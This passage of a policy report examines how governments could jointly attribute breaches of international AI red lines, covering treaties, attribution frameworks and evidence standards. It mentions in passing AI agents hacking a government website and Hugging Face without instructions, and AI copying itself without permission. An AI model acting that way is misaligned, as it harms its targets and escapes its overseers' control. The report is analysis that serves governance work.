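| Russian propaganda on X, disclosed in July 2024 | US and partner agencies | The agencies, which published part of it | US, Dutch and Canadian agencies named Russian state-sponsored actors | Yes, jointly | No international rule |
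| Copying of American AI models, disclosed in September 2026 | AI companies and US agencies | Mostly the American AI companies | Three US agencies named six Chinese companies | The United States alone | The American companies' terms of use |

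## Could joint naming establish that an AI red line has been crossed?

Joint naming could help establish that a state's armed forces had used AI in a forbidden way, if states had first agreed on what was forbidden. So far, they have agreed on few AI red lines, and hardly any are legally binding. Joint naming would be much less useful against a company that was secretly building a forbidden system, because other governments might never find out.

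### Which red lines have states agreed on?

In September 2025 two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines, meaning bans on AI uses or behaviours that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

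The organisers don't endorse particular red lines, but they give examples of forbidden uses, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and forbidden behaviours, such as an AI system copying itself without human permission. Someone, possibly a government, has to choose a use. A behaviour is harder to blame on a state because it can occur without anyone wanting it.

By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted, though they had made some progress on parts of it:

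| Red line | What governments have done | Who must obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses banned by the EU AI Act, such as social scoring | Passed a law | Those who supply or use AI in the EU, except for military and national security purposes |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Adopted a UNESCO recommendation in 2021 | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| AI control of nuclear weapons | The US and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans must stay in control | Nobody legally; it is a political promise |
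| Military decisions without humans | The US and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved, according to the US | Nobody legally; neither side has explained how it will work |
| Weapons that choose their own targets | Agreed to draft a text in 2027 and 2028 | Nobody yet |
| AI that humans cannot control | Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact" in November 2026 | Nobody; it is a proposal |

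Only the EU's bans are binding. Regulators can fine a company that breaks them, and the company can challenge the fine in court, so enforcing them doesn't require joint naming. The bans are also little help in accusing a foreign state, because countries outside the EU never agreed to them and the law exempts military uses.

UNESCO's recommendation covers many more countries. All 193 members of the UN's education, science and culture agency adopted it, including China and Russia, though the United States was not a member at the time. Like the UN cyber norms of 2015, it is not legally binding, but accusers could cite it as a text that the accused country had accepted.

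Existing treaties already cover some AI red lines. A state that used AI to develop a nerve agent would violate the Chemical Weapons Convention just as it would without AI, and the OPCW has the power to investigate. Accusers could cite that ban without having to prove what the AI had contributed.

The American and Chinese promise to involve humans in military AI decisions would be much harder to use. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it in a television interview after the two presidents met in Shenzhen. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the promise will work. A human might be "involved" by approving every strike or only by switching the system on, so an accused government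 could choose whichever meaning suited it.

Governments have struggled to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful weapons, take decisions by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they failed to start negotiating a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia said the existing laws of war were enough and refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states will decide whether the text should be binding only after they have drafted it.

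Britain hopes to reach agreement on the Manchester Compact in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, listed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
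- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

These are aims, and most are too broad for anyone to say exactly when a state has breached them. Quick reporting comes closest to a usable rule, but it would need a deadline. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. Without a deadline, people can only argue about whether that was too long.

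Britain wants this agreement before it passes an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), published by the think tank Chatham House, argues that the agreement needs the support of the United States and China. That may be difficult to get, because President Trump told the UN in September that his country would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

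The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines the same month (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In late November, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within another year a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*).

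### The four parts of a finding

If states agreed on a red line and some of them believed that another state had crossed it, they would have to show what happened, who did it, which rule forbade it and why the state was responsible. This four-part test is an inference from the legal test for a wrongful act, which requires only that the conduct was the state's and that it breached an obligation. The four-part test lists the facts separately because they may be the hardest part to prove with AI.

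A finding fails if any part of it fails. If the accusers were 95 percent sure of each part (what happened, who did it and the link to the state), and these judgements were independent, they would be only about 86 percent sure of all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Describing the whole finding with a single phrase such as "almost certainly" could hide which part was weakest.

Here is how the test applies to NotPetya, to the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia and to an imaginary training run, the long computation in which a developer builds an AI model:

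| | NotPetya | A drone whose software picks a civilian target | A forbidden training run hidden in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Clear from infected machines and server logs | The strike is clear; the software's role is an inference from the wreckage | Outsiders may never know |
| Who did it? | Public evidence pointed to a hacking group; the link to the GRU rested on secret intelligence | The Russian military | The laboratory, if anyone discovers the run |
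| Which rule? | Voluntary norms, which the accusers did not cite, and disputed law | A general ban on attacking civilians, but no specific rule on autonomous weapons | No binding international rule |
| Is the state responsible? | Yes, if the GRU did it | Yes, because its military used the drone | Probably not, unless it instructed, directed or controlled the laboratory |
| Where does the finding fail? | The rule, and public proof of who did it | The rule, and proof of what the AI did | First on what happened, then on the rule and the state's responsibility |

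If states agreed to ban weapons that choose their own targets, the drone case would become much stronger. The accusers would still have to show that the software had chosen the target, because the ban would not cover a drone that flew to coordinates someone had entered beforehand. They could accuse Russia of attacking civilians whether or not the software had chosen the target.

A new rule would do far less to expose the hidden training run. NotPetya left evidence on its victims' computers, but a training run has no victims and may leave evidence only in the developer's own records. Suppose states had banned AI that can improve itself without human permission, one of the campaign's examples. A model might have this ability for months before anyone used it, and only someone able to test the model could tell.

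Other governments might learn of a hidden training run from an employee or a spy, or when something went wrong. The public did not learn that OpenAI's unreleased research model could break into another company until after it had done so. Neither the campaign nor the attribution framework discussed below addresses hidden training runs in detail, so this part of the analysis is also inference.

### Why joint naming might suit AI

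Joint naming does not require a new treaty or a court. Any group of governments that agrees on the facts can make an accusation, and Russia cannot block it by objecting to a word in a final report. This matters for autonomous weapons, which the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed for more than ten years without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

Joint naming can also be quick. Governments blamed Russia for the Viasat hack in less than eleven weeks, while the civil aviation Council took more than three years to rule on MH17. Companies release new AI models every few months, so a ruling that took three years might concern a system no longer in use.

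Governments can also name a state that refuses to let inspectors in, as long as they have enough evidence from elsewhere. That evidence might be wreckage or intercepted orders for a drone strike, but for a hidden training run they would probably need a source inside the laboratory, and they could seldom reveal what that source told them.

An accusation could also help create a rule. If a varied group of governments condemned the Zaporizhzhia strike because software had chosen the target, they would be making the kind of "opening bid" that Finnemore and Hollis describe. But they would be proposing a red line, so they could not claim that Russia had crossed one it had already accepted.

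### Four objections, and the best replies

**Companies hold the evidence.** Hugging Face could not tell whose AI agent had broken into its systems until OpenAI came forward. The best reply is that governments can require companies to keep records and report incidents. Guterres has asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, and the Manchester Compact would include quick reporting. But a government can usually compel only companies in its jurisdiction. To accuse a laboratory in a rival country, it would have to rely on secret intelligence, as Britain did over NotPetya.

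**The accusing governments host the leading AI laboratories.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and the US government might prefer to accuse their foreign competitors. In September 2026 it accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, largely on evidence that must have come from American companies.

Other countries could learn to check the claims themselves. This is a better reply than saying that the countries with the best laboratories also have the people who best understand the technology. President Macron told the UN that countries need to be able to audit AI models and should not depend on a few private companies. A government would also be more believable if it had already publicly criticised a company from its own country for the same conduct.

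**Governments do not jointly accuse their allies of cyberattacks.** Nearly all their joint accusations have been against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. In late September 2026, news organisations reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions. Writing for the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, the lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem (2026) mentions this incident in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* and notes that such incidents have so far been between companies, or between companies and governments. If the agent had belonged to a Russian company, Australia's partners would probably have been quicker to ask what the Russian government knew.

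Defenders of joint naming can reply that a biased choice of cases doesn't make an accusation false, just as a speeding driver is still guilty if the police ignored everyone else. Allies can also complain privately or leave the matter to the courts, as with California's case against OpenAI. These replies defend individual findings, but not the claim that the red line applies to everyone. Governments outside the Western alliances already complain of a double standard over hacking, and they would have another reason to complain if joint statements always accused the same few countries.

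**The conduct may not be the state's own.** A private laboratory's actions don't automatically count as those of its home country. States could address this by agreeing that each government must stop companies on its territory from crossing the red line. The accusers would then have to show that the government had failed to take reasonable steps, rather than that it controlled the company. But they might still need evidence of what the government knew.

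It is also unclear what should happen when a government's AI does something nobody intended. Van Benthem imagines a state's defensive AI interfering with another country's sovereignty without its operators' knowledge. Lawyers would have to decide whether a state can violate sovereignty by accident.

Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language to settle this. A state that authorised an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for the harm it caused, whether or not a human chose the target. The state could escape responsibility only by showing that it had kept enough control and that the system had acted outside its programmed limits. This exception is too broad for a red line on loss of control, because it would excuse the state when an AI broke out of its limits despite good safeguards, which is the accident such a red line would be meant to prevent.

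### The Tripartite Attribution Framework

In February 2018 governments accused Russia in different terms, and many readers took these for a single claim. Accusers could avoid this by separating the questions they had answered from those they had not. The Tripartite Attribution Framework does so for AI systems that states use in cyberattacks. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, an October 2026 paper, set out its three levels:

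- Technical attribution establishes whose system acted. Investigators need several independent clues that point to a system under a state's control.
- Operational attribution establishes who deployed it. This requires a documented authorisation that identifies the unit or commander who set up and activated the system.
- Command attribution establishes who is answerable for the deployment. The commander must have known, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones.

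Proving attribution at one level does not prove it at another. Malik and colleagues consider the technical attribution of NotPetya "resolved" by the 2020 American indictment. They call the other two levels undocumented because nobody has published the chain of orders that allowed the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. Britain's case against the Kremlin lacked this evidence.

"Resolved" is too strong, though. No court has tested the indictment. Malik and colleagues cite NotPetya's use of Mimikatz as one clue, but anyone can download that tool. The reuse of code from KillDisk is better evidence, but it mainly links NotPetya to earlier attacks by the same hackers and doesn't show that they worked for the GRU.

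The three levels could also mislead people about the law. Under the rule on state organs, which Malik and colleagues also accept, Russia is responsible if the GRU launched NotPetya, even if nobody finds the order. The legal case for attribution can therefore be complete even with two levels unproven. Those levels matter mainly for holding individual commanders responsible.

Even then, command attribution may be very hard to prove. In 2004 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that a commander must have had information warning of the crimes. The International Criminal Court's "should have known" standard is broader, but an AI system may act so fast that its commander gets no warning.

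The framework was designed for cyberattacks, but applying it to other cases shows where it helps. With the Zaporizhzhia drone, the accusers could identify whose system it was but not who had given the order. After OpenAI's disclosures, they could say whose models had attacked Hugging Face and who had been running them, but the legal tests would not apply because OpenAI isn't a state. With a hidden training run, they could not apply the framework at all, because nobody has yet used the system against anyone.

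So the framework breaks the question of who did it into finer parts, but it assumes that the accusers already know what happened and which rule applies. It would work best as a form that each government fills in before a joint statement. If the governments had published such forms in 2018, readers would have seen immediately how few claims all of them had made.

Malik and colleagues also propose a fourth, non-legal level. A government that authorised an autonomous cyber system for an attack that might harm civilian infrastructure would have to notify a committee of its own legislature within 72 hours. The committee would later publish a finding that left out secrets. The researchers examined oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that only the US congressional intelligence committees, if any, could legally receive such a notice today. The laws that let the British and Australian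 committees see secret material also generally bar them from examining current operations.

If legislatures changed those laws, the committees could examine the conduct of democracies whose allies are unlikely to name them. This would not help with countries that lack independent oversight, such as China, where Malik and colleagues say no institution has a comparable role.

### What would make a finding more credible?

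Researchers, campaigners and governments have proposed several of the safeguards below. Treating them as conditions for joint naming is this report's inference, and no group of governments has adopted these conditions.

States would need to agree on a threshold before anyone had a particular culprit in mind. The campaign for AI red lines wants them to be "clear and verifiable". Leading AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to define the risks they would consider intolerable, but each sets its own limits. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

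A numerical threshold can still leave room for argument. Nayak and colleagues score human control over an autonomous cyber weapon by how well the state that uses it can do five things, each rated from 0 to 1: understand the system (U), predict it (P), override it (O), intervene in time (T) and audit it afterwards (A). The total is:

0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

NotPetya gets 0.23. The pass mark rises with the probability that the target is civilian, p, and with R, the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm:

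0.70p + 0.30(1 − 1/R)

If p is 0.85 and R is 15, a system needs 0.875 to pass. Nayak and colleagues invented a well-governed defensive system and scored it at 0.91, so it passed. Three separate copies of a language model, using the same instructions, scored it between 0.80 and 0.82, so it failed. The copies also scored all the real operations even lower than the researchers had, so NotPetya failed under both sets of scores.

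The researchers say their weights are only illustrative, but the experiment shows that a borderline verdict can depend on who does the scoring. States would therefore have to agree on the assessors and the method as well as the number.

AI safety institutes could do the technical assessment and publish it separately from the governments' accusation. Britain partly did this over NotPetya, when the NCSC published its own statement. An institute might report that an AI system could copy itself without permission, and ministers would then decide whether to hold a state responsible. The campaign's organisers suggest that the existing international network of these institutes could help verify red lines.

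The institutes would need protection from political pressure, since most belong to governments. They would also need access to the system, and even perfect tests would not let them assess a model they didn't know existed. Britain's institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

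The accusers should also publish at least a minimum amount of evidence. Nayak and colleagues want a rule that excludes any claim based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. They suggest that governments could submit such evidence to a court under seal, but joint naming doesn't involve a court. Applied strictly, their rule would have prevented governments from blaming the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018.

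A less demanding minimum would require the accusers to publish the evidence of what the AI did, their confidence in each of the four parts, and the number of governments that investigated separately. Outside experts could examine the secret evidence and write their own report, as METR and Redwood Research did after OpenAI gave them access to evidence about its models.

The accused state should have a chance to answer before the accusation becomes public. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They could use it to find out whether an apparent attack was an accident. The accusers would need to set a deadline, or the accused state could delay the finding by promising to investigate.

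Finally, the signatories should come from more than one alliance. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Russia would find it harder to dismiss an accusation as a Western campaign if it came from this group rather than from the Five Eyes. But if all seven relied on the same American briefing, their signatures would add political support but almost no evidence.

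Some countries would need help to judge the evidence themselves. Burnham has offered other governments the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, although a country that relied on it would not be fully independent of Britain. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could give more neutral advice. Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The panel could explain what a particular test can show about an AI system, and each government could then decide whether the evidence against the accused was good enough to sign a joint attribution.
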